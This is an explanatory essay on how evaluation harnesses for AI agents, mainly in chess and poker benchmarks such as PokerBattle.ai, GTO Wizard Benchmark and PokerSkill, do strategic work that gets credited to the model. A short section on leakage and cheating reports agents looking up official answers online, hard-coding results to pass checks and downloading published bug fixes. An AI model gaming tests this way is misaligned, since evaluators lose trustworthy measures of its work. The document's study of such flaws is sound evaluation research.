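# When an evaluation harness supplies the information that does the strategic work

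## What an evaluation harness supplies and why it affects a score

An AI agent consists of a trained model and the software that lets the model act. The model, usually a large language model, receives text or images and produces the next piece of output. It cannot by itself look at a chessboard, place a bet or edit a file. The software describes the situation to the model, gives it tools, reads its reply and carries out the actions in that reply. Engineers call this software the harness, and many papers call it the scaffold. Researchers test the model and harness together, but leaderboards commonly list the score under the model's name alone.

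Reporting a score under the model's name alone is misleading when the harness has done part of the strategic work. A poker harness can calculate the odds of completing a hand, track how often an opponent bluffs, or identify the best play. If this raises the score, a reader who sees only the model's name credits the model with calculations that ordinary code performed.

### How an agent test runs

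Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a success criterion, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. The guide separates the agent harness, which turns a model into an agent, from the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks, records the steps and grades the results. In games, one program often does both jobs, so "harness" can mean everything around the model during a trial: prompts, state descriptions, tools, memory, checks and retries.

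In a chess evaluation, the game program holds the state, meaning the position of every piece and whose turn it is. On each turn, the harness reads the state, writes it out as a diagram or a list of pieces, and combines it with the rules, a required reply format and any notes from earlier turns to make a prompt. The model replies with some reasoning and either a move or a request for a tool, such as a list of the legal moves. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. When the reply contains a move, the harness parses it, which means finding the move in the text and translating it into a command for the game program. If the move is illegal or unreadable, the model may get a warning and another try, or it may lose the game at once. A legal move changes the state, and the process repeats. When the game ends or the trial runs out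 of budget, the grader records a score.

Routine steps in this loop, such as parsing and retries, can also decide games. In the chess experiments in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), the parser accepted several notations but rejected ambiguous moves, and unreadable answers counted as illegal moves. Malformed answers made up 0.07% of GPT-4o's replies and 14.4% of Claude Opus's, so a more forgiving parser would barely change GPT-4o's result but could noticeably improve Claude Opus's. Retries after illegal moves matter at least as much. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a small Google model, in a Kaggle chess competition.

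*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six parts. One part converts raw feedback into observations the model can use, and another selects the instructions, history and tool descriptions that go into the prompt. A control part handles retries and stopping. An action part maps the model's proposals onto real operations, an update part maintains the memory, and a governing part enforces permissions, budgets and checks. This scheme separates what the model proposes from what the harness executes. A grader that checks the final state of a game measures only the consequences of executed moves, all of which the harness helped produce, so the score reflects a particular model in a particular harness.

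The harness's effect on a score varies widely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 percentage points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5.0. They had picked models that ranked close together, which keeps the second range small. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three commercial or open-source coding harnesses and found that, on hard tasks, switching harnesses typically changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same setup. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), another coding test, the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success and the model 2.7%. The studies compared different kinds of harness, which explains some of the disagreement. The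 first tested a deliberately stripped harness against one with error recovery and self-checking, while the other two compared finished harnesses that all gave the model a workable way to read, edit and run code. None of these harnesses supplied part of the fix that the model had to find. Game harnesses sometimes do supply part of the solution, so an average over coding harnesses is a poor guide to their effect.

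### How much of the decision the harness settles

Whether help from a harness spoils a test depends on what the test is for. The strategic work in a task is the part that separates strong players from weak ones and that the test is meant to measure. For poker, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) lists this work as quantifying uncertainty, inferring opponents' hands and adapting to their playing styles. Dealing the cards and adding up the pot are not strategic work, so a harness can do them for the model without weakening any conclusion about its poker.

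Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, turn this into a rule that a harness must leave to the model every decision the benchmark claims to measure. If it doesn't, the designers can return those decisions to the model or relabel the score as the whole system's. Their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, broke the rule. It asks an agent to extract trade records from an unreliable data service by retrying failed requests, fetching every page and removing duplicates, but the published harness did all of this itself. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a script containing no language model scored 96.8. The grader was also faulty because it checked the form of a submission but never compared the data with the correct records. Repairing the grader alone would have revealed no differences between models, because under the original harness all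 seven models in a controlled comparison submitted identical data. After repairs to both the harness and the grader, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

Harness help ranges from adding up the pot to playing the whole game, and the kinds in between can be ordered roughly by how much of the decision they settle. Formatting settles the least. It presents what a player could see anyway in a form the model can read. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes across a grid, the harness in *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reads the grid from the game's internal data and gives it to the model as symbols. Without harness support, more than three quarters of the models often scored zero on Sokoban and on the courtroom game Ace Attorney. Supplying symbols removes an irrelevant obstacle from a test of planning, but it defeats the purpose of a test of vision, because the model no longer has to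 read the grid from an image.

Derived facts are information that the harness computes from the visible state and that the model could in principle compute too, such as a list of legal chess moves. *LLM CHESS* (2025) describes an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the change, on the tool that supplies this list. Without the tool, o4-mini's score fell from 61.7 to 36.7, while Grok 3 Mini's rose from 73.3 to 86.7. Printing the list in every prompt raised the scores to 68.3 and 93.3. Each setting had only 30 games per model, so Grok's improvement without the tool is equivalent to about four losses becoming wins, which could easily happen by chance. The drop for o4-mini is harder to attribute to chance, and it indicates that working out which moves were legal was a real part of the difficulty for that model.

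A harness supplies privileged facts when it reveals something that ordinary play would hide, such as an opponent's cards or an unexplored part of a map. A harness that reads a game's internal data can do this by accident, because the visible and hidden state are often stored together. How much of a decision a privileged fact settles varies from turn to turn, which is one reason to treat the ordering as approximate.

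An evaluation goes further by grading a position or an option, such as with a win probability or a chess engine's estimate of who stands better. A model that receives an evaluation of every legal move only has to pick the move with the highest number. A recommendation removes even that step by naming a move or a plan, though it can be quite general. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares two harnesses for Craftax, a survival game with dungeon floors. Basic provides the core rules and the running conversation, and Guided Memory adds an extended game guide, strategic advice for the current floor and an organised notebook. Both leave each action to the model. But any difference between their scores combines the effects of better memory and the advice, and separating them would require another run with the notebook but without the advice.

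The last category is restriction, in which the harness removes some legal choices before the model decides. Lou and colleagues' work shows how easily a harness can go from enforcing the rules to playing the game. They had Gemini-2.5-Flash write code in advance for 16 one-player games. In one version, the code only checked the model's moves and prompted the model again when a move was illegal, and the average reward rose from 0.673 to 0.745. In another, the code chose every move, with no model running during play, and scored 0.870, ahead of the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. The model deserves some credit for the 0.870 because it wrote the code, but that credit is for programming with feedback from many practice games. The paper also describes an intermediate design, in which code proposes a set of legal moves and the model ranks them. If that set leaves out good moves, or leaves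 out only bad ones, the code has already made part of the choice.

### One poker hand at each level

In Texas Hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. Suppose four shared cards have been dealt, a stage called the turn. A player holds two hearts and two of the shared cards are hearts, so a heart as the fifth shared card would complete a flush. The pot is 100 chips and the opponent bets 50.

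Calling costs 50 and makes the pot 200. The call breaks even if the player wins 50/200 of the time, or 25%. The player has seen six cards, which leaves 46 unseen, and 9 of those are hearts. The chance of a heart is therefore 9/46, or 19.6%. Assume that the flush always wins, that anything else loses, and that nobody bets again. The average result of calling is then

(9/46 × 200) − 50 ≈ −10.9 chips,

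against zero for folding. A harness can stop at any point along this calculation.

| What the harness supplies | What remains for the model |
|---|---|
| The cards, the pot and the bet | Work out the price of the call, count the hearts and the unseen cards, compare, and judge the opponent and the betting still to come |
| Also: "calling needs 25%" | Count 9 hearts among 46 cards, compare, and judge the opponent and later betting |
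| Also: "the chance of winning is 19.6%" | Notice that 19.6 is less than 25, and judge the opponent and later betting |
| Also: "calling loses 10.9 chips on average" | Judge whether the assumptions behind that number hold |
| Also: "fold" | Accept the advice or overrule it |
| Folding as the only option | Nothing |

Even well down the table, the player still has to judge the later betting, and that judgement affects how many chips the player wins. If a heart comes, the opponent may call another bet. The player's call now breaks even if the player expects to collect about 56 extra chips, on average, each time the flush arrives. Whether this opponent would pay that much depends on the opponent's hand and habits. The player might also raise, hoping that the opponent folds a better hand. A harness that prints only the two percentages therefore does the arithmetic but leaves the player to read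 the opponent. That may be a reasonable division for a test of adaptation to playing styles, but it gives the answer away in a test of reasoning about odds. If the harness also states how often this opponent calls large bets on the last card, it removes much of the need to adapt.

Showing the player the opponent's cards, which are privileged information, barely changes the chance of a heart. With 44 cards left unseen, that chance becomes 20.5% if the opponent holds no hearts and 15.9% if the opponent holds two, both below 25%. The leak helps because the player no longer has to guess what the opponent is betting with.

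When the harness's suggestion to fold is correct, a model that understands the hand and a model that follows every suggestion will both fold. An evaluator can distinguish them only on hands where the suggestion is wrong. Because folding is the only option on this hand, every model gets the same result, as would random choice.

### Leaked answers and cheating

Two better-known problems also inflate scores. The first is leakage, where the test questions and answers may have been in the model's training data. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gives this risk as a reason to test models on games, where a live opponent keeps producing new positions. The second is cheating, where the model passes without doing the task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found eight cases in which agents on a web-research test had looked up the official answer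 online, and several in which agents on scientific programming tasks hard-coded plausible results to pass the checks.

The remedies for these problems don't stop a harness from doing the strategic work for the model. Freshly dealt cards prevent memorisation and a secure grader prevents cheating, but a harness that prints "19.6%" will print the right number for the fresh cards too, and a model that doesn't cheat will still use it. In some cases, the harness itself leaks test material or makes cheating possible. Kapoor and colleagues found that one harness for a customer-service test included test examples in its prompt, so the leak came from the harness rather than from training. In Liu and Han's early runs, the harness allowed web access, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models the agent downloaded the published fix for the bug it was meant to repair. They discarded those runs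 and cut the network connection.

### Four runs that separate model from harness

Separating the model's contribution to a score from the harness's takes up to four runs on the same tasks. A bare run gives the model little more than the raw state, the rules and a way to act. A harness-only baseline keeps the harness but replaces the model with a trivial rule, such as "take the first option offered"; the script that scored 96.8 on ComtradeBench was one such baseline. The ordinary test uses both model and harness. The fourth run uses neither and gives the score expected with no skill, for instance by picking legal chess moves at random. Formulas for dividing a score use these four results, and they work only if every run with a harness uses the same one. The code that scored 0.870 by itself in *AutoHarness* cannot serve as the baseline for the 0.745 run, because that run used a different harness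 that only checked moves. Bare runs also need careful interpretation. On ComtradeBench, Llama-3.3-70B retrieved about 83% of the records when the harness handled the paging and the final file, but submitted an empty file when it had to do everything itself. Its score of zero reflects trouble submitting the work and is little evidence of how well it would have chosen.

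## Poker tournaments in which the harness computes the statistics

In late October 2025, nine large language models played no-limit Texas Hold'em against one another for five days on the website PokerBattle.ai. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* credits the site to the developer Max Pavlov. Each model started with $100,000 in play money, and the forced bets were $10 and $20. According to SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results*, OpenAI's o3 finished first after 3,799 hands with a profit of $36,691. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with $33,641, xAI's Grok came third with $28,796, and Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire bankroll.

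The announcement ruled out tools and code execution so that the models would have to decide by language alone. But the harness ran its own code before each decision. A commenter in SweetSoftPillow's Hacker News discussion *Poker Tournament for LLMs* copied out the site's description of the prompts. Each prompt gave the players' positions and stacks, the model's own cards, running statistics on every player across the whole tournament, and any notes the model had written about its opponents after earlier hands. The model replied with its reasoning and an action. If the reply was late or unreadable, the harness folded the hand.

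The prompt therefore held two records of each opponent, the statistics that the harness computed and the notes that the model wrote. One of Grok's notes on Claude describes a single hand, in which Claude called twice and then folded to a bet on the fourth shared card. Grok concluded that Claude plays passively and gives up under later pressure. This is opponent modelling in the full sense, because Grok both chose the evidence and interpreted it, but the evidence was only one hand. The harness's statistics covered every hand, and the model had only to interpret them.

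### What the statistics measure

The description names three statistics: VPIP, PFR and 3-bet. VPIP stands for "voluntarily put money in pot" and is the share of hands in which a player chooses to put in chips. Forced bets don't count. Li (2026), in *CEO-Poker*, an undergraduate honours thesis at NYU Shanghai, defines it over T hands as

VPIP = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T) / T,

where v is 1 for a hand in which the player chose to call, bet or raise, and 0 otherwise. PFR, the preflop raise rate, has the same form but counts only hands in which the player raised before the first shared cards appeared. The 3-bet rate is the share of opportunities in which a player re-raises someone else's preflop raise. The name comes from counting the big blind as the first bet and the raise as the second.

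Poker players read VPIP and PFR together. Someone with a high VPIP is "loose" and enters many hands, often with weak cards. Every preflop raise also counts towards VPIP, so the gap between the two numbers is the share of hands that the player entered without raising before the flop. Someone with a large gap is "passive" and calls much more often than they raise.

One model's reasoning, quoted in SweetSoftPillow's thread, applies this directly. Using the harness's numbers, the model described Llama as "a loose passive player (64.5% VPIP, only 29.5% PFR)". The gap is 35 percentage points, so the label fits. It is also useful, because a middling pair is worth more against someone who plays two hands in three than against someone who plays one in five. In the same sentence, the model misread its own hand, which it had to interpret for itself. It described its pair of tens as middle pair, but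 the shared cards were two nines and a ten, so no card on the table was higher than a ten.

Errors of this kind were common. Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who once founded a language-model lab, analysed the tournament's hands and the models' reasoning. Van der Hoeven reports in *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* that she found models misstating their own hands, misreading the shared cards and then using these mistakes to justify aggressive bets. The organiser had considered printing each model's current hand in the prompt, but there was too little time before the event to test the change. If he had made it, the harness would have taken over another of the models' tasks, and they would probably have looked like better poker players.

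Livschitz also found that the stronger models cited VPIP, raise rates and 3-bet rates when they decided to target loose opponents. The harness computed these statistics, but the models had to judge how far to trust them and often overreacted to small samples. The standard error of a percentage p after n hands is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a VPIP of 64.5% is uncertain by about 10 points after 25 hands and by 1.5 points after 1,000. The 3-bet rate settles much more slowly because players get fewer chances to re-raise. After 20 chances, each re-raise accounts for 5 points of a player's rate.

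According to Livschitz, the best models played well before the flop and much worse after it. All three named statistics describe preflop habits, so the models were strongest where the harness helped them most. But preflop play also has the most standardised published advice of any part of poker, and a model could have learned that advice in training. A tournament with a single version of the prompt can't show which explanation is right.

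### Whether 3,799 hands can separate first from second

The difference between o3 and Claude was $3,050. In the usual unit for comparing poker players, big blinds per 100 hands, that is

(3,050 / 20) / 3,799 × 100 ≈ 4.0.

A gap of 4 big blinds per 100 hands would show a large difference in skill over a long enough run, but in a run this short it is almost no evidence of one. If each model's results have a standard deviation of 80 big blinds per 100 hands, a common figure for people at no-limit tables, then the standard error of one model's win rate over 38 blocks of 100 hands is 80/√38, or about 13. For the difference between two models it is about 18, and slightly more in practice because the models win chips from each other. The observed gap is less than a quarter of that, so two equally skilled players would finish at least this far apart more than four times in five.

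The models would have to play about 320,000 hands, more than a year at the tournament's pace, for a true difference of 4 big blinds per 100 hands to reach two standard errors. The luck of a single deal could also have reversed the order of first and second place. In one hand that van der Hoeven describes, o3 held a pair of aces against Gemini's pair of queens, and Gemini put in 500 big blinds ($10,000), over three times the final gap between first and second.

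By the same arithmetic, o3 won 48 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly four standard errors above zero, so it is reasonable to conclude that it was a winning player in this field. The field matters because Llama lost $100,000, slightly more than the top three models' combined winnings of $99,128. Much of the contest was over who could take chips from Llama, a very loose player, and every opponent's prompt included the harness's statistics on how loosely Llama played.

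Pavlov did not present the event as a proper benchmark. He wrote that a proper benchmark would need tens of thousands of hands, two models at a time, and every deal played twice with the seats swapped so that both models get the same cards. He thought his format was useful mainly for seeing how models' reasoning goes wrong.

### Do the statistics spoil the test?

The commenter who copied out the prompt description was disappointed that the models received statistics about each other. He thought it seemed "kind of like cheating", since they relied heavily on the numbers, and would have preferred that they use only their notes. The complaint has some force, because adapting to opponents starts with noticing what they do. A model that reads "64.5% VPIP" did not have to notice how often Llama entered pots, remember it across hundreds of hands or keep a tally.

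People who play poker online also use software to compute these statistics. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, Joel Freed of PokerTracker's parent company calls PokerTracker the leading tracking software for online players and says it has been around since 2001. Programs like this read the record of past hands and can display each opponent's VPIP and PFR beside their seat. A player who uses one doesn't compute the statistics either, but still has to decide how to use them.

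This reply is right that the statistics are not privileged facts, since they came from actions that everyone at the table could see. Supplying them also makes the tournament a fair imitation of online poker as many people play it. But o3, like a person who wins with tracking software, has only shown that it can win with that help. The popularity of PokerTracker has no bearing on whether a model can work out an opponent's style from play.

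All nine models saw the same kind of statistics, so none had a special advantage, but the ranking could still depend on the statistics. Supplying a tally helps a model with poor notes more than a model with good ones, and it favors models that are good at using percentages. A better comparison would replace the statistics with a plain record of earlier hands and let each model do its own counting. Deleting the statistics without adding that record would also remove the evidence they summarize, because the prompt, according to the published description, contained no record of past hands apart from the model's notes.

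### Adding the statistics and the odds separately

Li did run the same model with and without such help. In the thesis, Qwen 3.5 Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, plays 1,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against each of seven simple programs. In the bare condition, the prompt gives the cards, the betting so far, the bet sizes and the player's position. A second condition adds a summary of the opponent's past behaviour. A third replaces that summary with the hand's equity, the pot odds, the size of the pot, the amount needed to call and the smallest and largest legal raise. The fourth includes both the summary and these figures.

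| Total winnings in chips | No opponent statistics | Opponent statistics | Gain from statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equity figures | 1,493,700 | 4,130,400 | 2,636,700 |
| Equity figures | 8,717,849 | 11,348,300 | 2,630,451 |
| Gain from equity figures | 7,224,149 | 7,217,900 | |

Taken at face value, the equity figures were worth almost three times as much as the opponent statistics, and the two gains were roughly additive. The interaction (the total with both aids, minus each total with one aid, plus the total with neither) was −6,249 chips, less than one chip per hand.

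That agreement, to within a few thousand chips, is a coincidence. Li lists each player's stack as 20,000 chips, and one of the seven programs bets all of it every time. If the model calls 300 of those bets and wins or loses about 20,000 chips on each, luck alone gives its total a standard deviation of around 350,000 chips. Li ran each match once. If all seven matches were that noisy, the difference between two totals would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 million. The gain from equity is more than five times that figure, but the gain from statistics is only about twice it. A repeat of the experiment could easily give an interaction of a million chips in either direction.

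The near-perfect sum also conceals large differences between opponents. The results without equity figures were as follows.

| Opponent | How it plays | Bare | With statistics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-In | Bets its whole stack | 646,550 | 1,431,800 | +785,250 |
| Always Call | Never folds or raises | 702,650 | 263,250 | −439,400 |
| Always Raise | Raises whenever it can | 275,950 | 1,682,800 | +1,406,850 |
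| Check-Fold | Folds to any real bet | 477,100 | 539,700 | +62,600 |
| Random | Picks moves at random | 604,500 | 751,850 | +147,350 |
| Equity Threshold | Continues against a bet if its equity is at least 50% | −930,450 | −194,400 | +736,050 |
| Equity-EV | Picks the move with the best estimated value | −282,600 | −344,600 | −62,000 |

More than half of the net gain came from playing against Always Raise. Against Always Call, the model did worse with the statistics than without them, even though that opponent's one habit should be obvious from any set of statistics. Li suggests that a single model may overreact to such numbers. That would match Livschitz's finding, but one noisy match isn't enough to establish it.

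### What the equity figures gave away

The equity figures helped so much partly because five of the seven opposing programs never look at their cards. Li's harness estimated equity by dealing out the unknown cards at random 3,000 times and counting how often the model's hand won. This treats the opponent as equally likely to hold any two cards, which is exactly right for those five programs because their bets carry no information about their hands. It would be wrong for a normal player, who usually has a good hand when making a large bet.

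Against All-In, the harness supplied nearly everything the model needed to play correctly. Suppose the model has posted the big blind of 100 chips and All-In bets 20,000. Calling takes another 19,900 chips and makes a pot of 40,000, so the call breaks even at an equity of 49.75%. There is no later betting, and the model can infer nothing from the bet. It only has to compare its equity with the break-even figure, and the prompt contained both numbers.

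The same figure can mislead a model against a stronger opponent. A pair of eights wins about 69% of the time against two random cards, but only about 19% of the time against a higher pair. If an opponent bets heavily only with high pairs, a model that relies on the harness's 69% may make a very bad call. This may be one reason the help did not carry over to games against Slumbot, a strong public program that plays close to equilibrium. Every version of the model lost to Slumbot over 1,000 hands. The versions with one kind of help had steadier results than the bare model, which lost 131,850 chips. Check-Fold, the program that gives up against any real bet, lost only 80,450 chips to Slumbot.

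The equity condition also changed several things at once. To win as much as possible from Always Call, a player should bet the maximum with a good hand, and the prompt in this condition stated the maximum. Some of the 7.2 million chips may have come from that line rather than from the odds. The printed prompt for the bare condition told the model to output only its move, so the model could not work out the odds in its answer. A model that can reason at length before it acts, as the PokerBattle.ai models could, might gain much less from the same figures.

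A more serious problem is that some of the totals are impossible under the stated rules. Check-Fold, as the thesis defines it, puts in at most the 100-chip big blind and then folds to any bet, so it cannot lose more than 100,000 chips in 1,000 hands. Slumbot's 80,450 against it is within that limit, but the bare model's 477,100 exceeds it. Li's most elaborate system, in which several copies of the model advise one another, also exceeds it, with 189,100 without equity figures and 1,577,450 with them.

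The win rates also point to a fault. Always Call never folds, so the model can only win a hand by having the better cards at the end, which happens at most half the time on average, however well it plays. Li reports that the bare model won 57.4% of its 1,000 hands against Always Call, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. Higher stakes in the local matches could explain the extra chips from Check-Fold, but not this win rate. A likelier cause is that the software mishandled some moves, for example by turning a bet it couldn't carry out into a fold.

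The thesis therefore supports the fairly modest conclusion that supplying the odds probably helped this model a great deal against programs that ignore their cards, and that supplying opponent statistics may have helped too. The sizes of the gains and their neat sum are unreliable. The thesis also has no total for a harness-only baseline, such as a program that calls whenever equity exceeds the pot odds and plays the same seven opponents. Against the five that ignore their cards, such a program might do about as well as the model with equity figures, which would mean that the language model adds very little.

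### Tests in which the model keeps its own record

Other poker tests leave more of the opponent modelling to the model. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. One stated aim is to see how models change their decisions from hand to hand, given context on how the other players have behaved. That context can run to more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. To estimate how loose an opponent is, a model has to find the relevant hands in that text.

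*Readable Minds* (2026) looked at what models do with such a record. Across 20 sessions, it varied whether the agents had memory of earlier hands and whether they were given written poker advice. The agents developed models of their opponents only when they had memory, so advice alone was not enough. But the labels they gave their opponents pointed in the right direction only 55.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. An evaluator who checked only whether the agents wrote about their opponents would have found plenty of opponent modelling but missed how often the labels were wrong.

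This makes the PokerBattle.ai statistics look more important. A figure such as "64.5% VPIP" is correct however a model interprets it. If models can hardly identify an opponent's tendencies on their own, then the harness did part of the analysis that they do poorly. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments used different agents and formats, and a label such as "aggressive" is harder to get right than a tally.

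Memory doesn't help every model equally either. *Poker Arena* gives its agents memory within a hand, within a session and across sessions, and its ablation found that persistent memory helped some of the seven models. The benchmark also scores play on nine separate skills, such as bet sizing, and these scores rank the models differently than their winnings do. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most first places, 14 in 50 sessions of 1,000 hands each, but came only fifth on its average skill score. If all seven models played in every session and were equally good, each would average about seven first places, so luck probably doesn't explain the 14. Perhaps the nine skills leave out something that wins chips, or the scoring measures some of them badly. Either way, the winnings alone would not show which part of the game a model was good at.

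In one experiment, GENSTRAT, another test of strategic play, does the opposite and tells the model its opponent's strategy. This reveals much more than VPIP does, since a strategy covers what the opponent will do in situations that haven't come up yet. This disclosure is useful when the same model also plays without it. If the model improves a lot once it knows the strategy, it was probably struggling to read its opponent. If it does no better, either it had already worked out the strategy or it doesn't know how to exploit it. Its winnings against an opponent with an obvious weakness can help distinguish these two explanations.

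## Poker agents given an expert's rules or a solver

The statistics on PokerBattle.ai described the opponents, but each model still had to decide how to play against them. Two research teams have built poker harnesses that also supply much of the strategy. One gives the model a rulebook by expert players, and the other lets it consult a solver, a program that computes a near-equilibrium strategy that even a perfect opponent could hardly exploit. Both teams report large improvements, but it is much less clear how much of the improvement comes from the model itself.

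### Language models alone against a near-equilibrium program

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, came close to a bare run. They work for GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker study tools ("GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal"). They had 14 model configurations each play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against the company's program, GTO Wizard AI, which learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself and computes its strategy during play. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand); 10 mbb/hand equals 1 big blind per 100 hands. Slumbot is the program that defeated every version of the model in the NYU Shanghai thesis. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's win rate at around 50 mbb/hand.

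The prompt describes the model as an expert playing against an AI solver and sets the goal of maximising its expected winnings. It lists the model's cards, the shared cards, the pot, both stacks, the betting so far, the legal actions, and the minimum and maximum raise. The model replies with an action, an amount if it bets, and one or two sentences of reasoning. It has no equity calculator or other tool, and the prompt contains no advice. The legal actions and raise limits are derived facts, but poker websites also display them, so supplying them barely weakens the test of strategy.

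Five thousand hands would normally be far too few. In actual chips, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting finished 290.5 mbb/hand ahead of GTO Wizard AI, almost six times a strong professional's win rate. Provost and colleagues therefore correct each result for luck, using a method called AIVAT. They can look up their own program's strategy, so they can work out which other hands it would have played in the same way. The method averages the result over all of those hands instead of using only the one that GTO Wizard AI happened to hold, which cuts GPT-5.4's win to 55.2. Next it removes the luck of the deal. Whenever cards come, it compares the estimated value of the new position with the average over all the cards that could have come, and subtracts the difference. GPT-5.4's cards were 95.9 better than average. The last step does the same for GTO Wizard AI's own actions, because a near-equilibrium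 player partly randomises between, say, betting and checking. Those choices happened to favour GPT-5.4 by 137.7. The corrected result is

55.2 − 95.9 − 137.7 = −178.4 mbb/hand,

which is a heavy loss. The corrections average out to zero over many hands, so they favour neither side, and they give the same precision as about ten times as many uncorrected hands.

| Player | Luck-corrected mbb/hand (± one standard error) |
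|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −160 ± 30 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −178 ± 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −414 ± 64 |
| Grok 4 | −600 ± 77 |
| Always folds | −646 ± 17 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 131 |
| Picks actions at random | −2,849 ± 151 |

Always folding is a more informative baseline than random play, because even GPT-4 looks competent compared with random play. Grok 4 did hardly better than always folding. A Grok model had come third on PokerBattle.ai, but the opponents there were weaker and the prompt included statistics about them.

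Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3, the best performer, got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, mostly by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Provost and colleagues print five errors of this kind, from GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in all five the second card is a spade. Their harness writes the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades as "Qd9s", which resembles "Q9s", the usual poker notation for a queen and a nine of the same suit ("s" for "suited"). The notation may therefore cause part of the problem, and a harness that spelled out "nine of spades" might fix that part without giving any strategic help. The notation doesn't explain other mistakes, such as GPT-4 concluding from a board with three fives that both players had five of a kind.

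The benchmark also leaves out a large part of poker because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. A model loses chips for moves that are bad against equilibrium play but isn't punished for being predictable. GPT-5.3, for example, re-raises only with its very best hands before the first shared cards are dealt, so an attentive opponent would fold to those re-raises. Good results against GTO Wizard AI are no evidence that a player, with or without a rulebook, would do well against someone who studies its habits.

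According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, no major language model had beaten the program by June 2026. The models had improved, though. In spring 2026, without help, GPT-5.5 lost 132 ± 25 mbb/hand and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 170 ± 28. Both runs were baselines for a test of the expert rulebook.

### How PokerSkill prepares a decision

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) kept GTO Wizard AI as the opponent and changed what the model receives. Before each decision, ordinary code labels the state of the game. One label describes the shared cards, for instance as "dry" when they make few straights or flushes possible and "wet" when they make many. Another puts the player's hand into one of 23 classes, 15 for made hands such as top pair and 8 for draws, which need another card to become strong.

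For a third label, the harness matches the betting to one of about 60 patterns and adds an interpretation. Suppose the player bet on the flop (the first three shared cards) and the turn (the fourth), and the opponent called both bets and then checked on the river (the fifth). The harness tells the model that the opponent probably lacks the very strongest hands, since a player holding one would have raised earlier. Li and colleagues describe this as presenting "the conclusion rather than the raw evidence".

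The labels determine which parts of the rulebook go into the prompt. The rulebook has five layers.

| Layer | When the model sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Always | Rules, legal actions and reply format |
| P2 | Before the flop | Which hands to raise, call or fold, and how often, for whichever of 12 situations applies |
| P3 | After the flop | General principles, such as keeping the pot small with a medium hand |
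| P4 | After the flop | Advice for this type of board, hand and betting pattern |
| P5 | On the river | When to bluff and when to call a possible bluff |

The harness then works out how much more betting the hand can stand. Each hand has an attack budget for its own bets and raises and a defence budget for calling the opponent's. Every bet uses up part of the budget according to its size relative to the pot:

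remaining budget = starting budget − (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where each w is the weight of an earlier bet. In the shortened table that Li and colleagues print, a bet of two-thirds of the pot has a weight of 0.85, a bet of 80% has a weight of 1.00, and a bet of the whole pot has a weight of 1.25.

For example, a player holds A♣ K♠ and acts last. The flop is K♥ 8♥ 3♣, which gives the player a pair of kings with the best side card. After a single raise before the flop, this hand starts with an attack budget of 3. The player bets two-thirds of the pot on the flop and 80% of the pot when the turn brings the 2♦. The opponent calls both bets, then checks on the river. A 9♠ on the river changes little, but a 9♥ puts a third heart on the table. The opponent may then have a flush, so the rulebook lowers the hand by 0.7 "levels", which appear to be points of budget.

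| | River is 9♠ | River is 9♥ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting attack budget | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Possible flush | 0 | −0.70 |
| Flop bet | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Turn bet | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Remaining | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| Instruction for the player who acts last | Must bet | Must not bet |

The instructions in the last row come from two thresholds in the prompt. With a good hand in this position, the model must bet if it has at least 1 point left and must not bet if it has 0.5 or less. The prompt also includes the instruction "Do NOT override ATTACK BUDGET with your own judgment about hand strength". The model can still choose how much to bet on the 9♠, but it has nothing left to decide on the 9♥, even though whether it recognises the danger of the third heart is something one might want a poker test to measure.

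As the last step before the model's turn, the code builds a list of "viable" actions from the budget, position, stack sizes and other conditions, and the prompt tells the model to choose from it. The list often leaves the model little choice. Li and colleagues print one complete hand, in which GPT-5.5 held the five and four of clubs. Before the flop, the harness referred the model to its table for this situation, and the model re-raised, giving only "GTO range table" as its reasoning. The flop gave the model a straight draw, and the only action listed was a bet of 25% of the pot. The model bet slightly more. On the turn, the only action listed was a check, and the model checked. On the river, with the draw missed, the list offered a large bluff, a small bet or a check, and the model bluffed.

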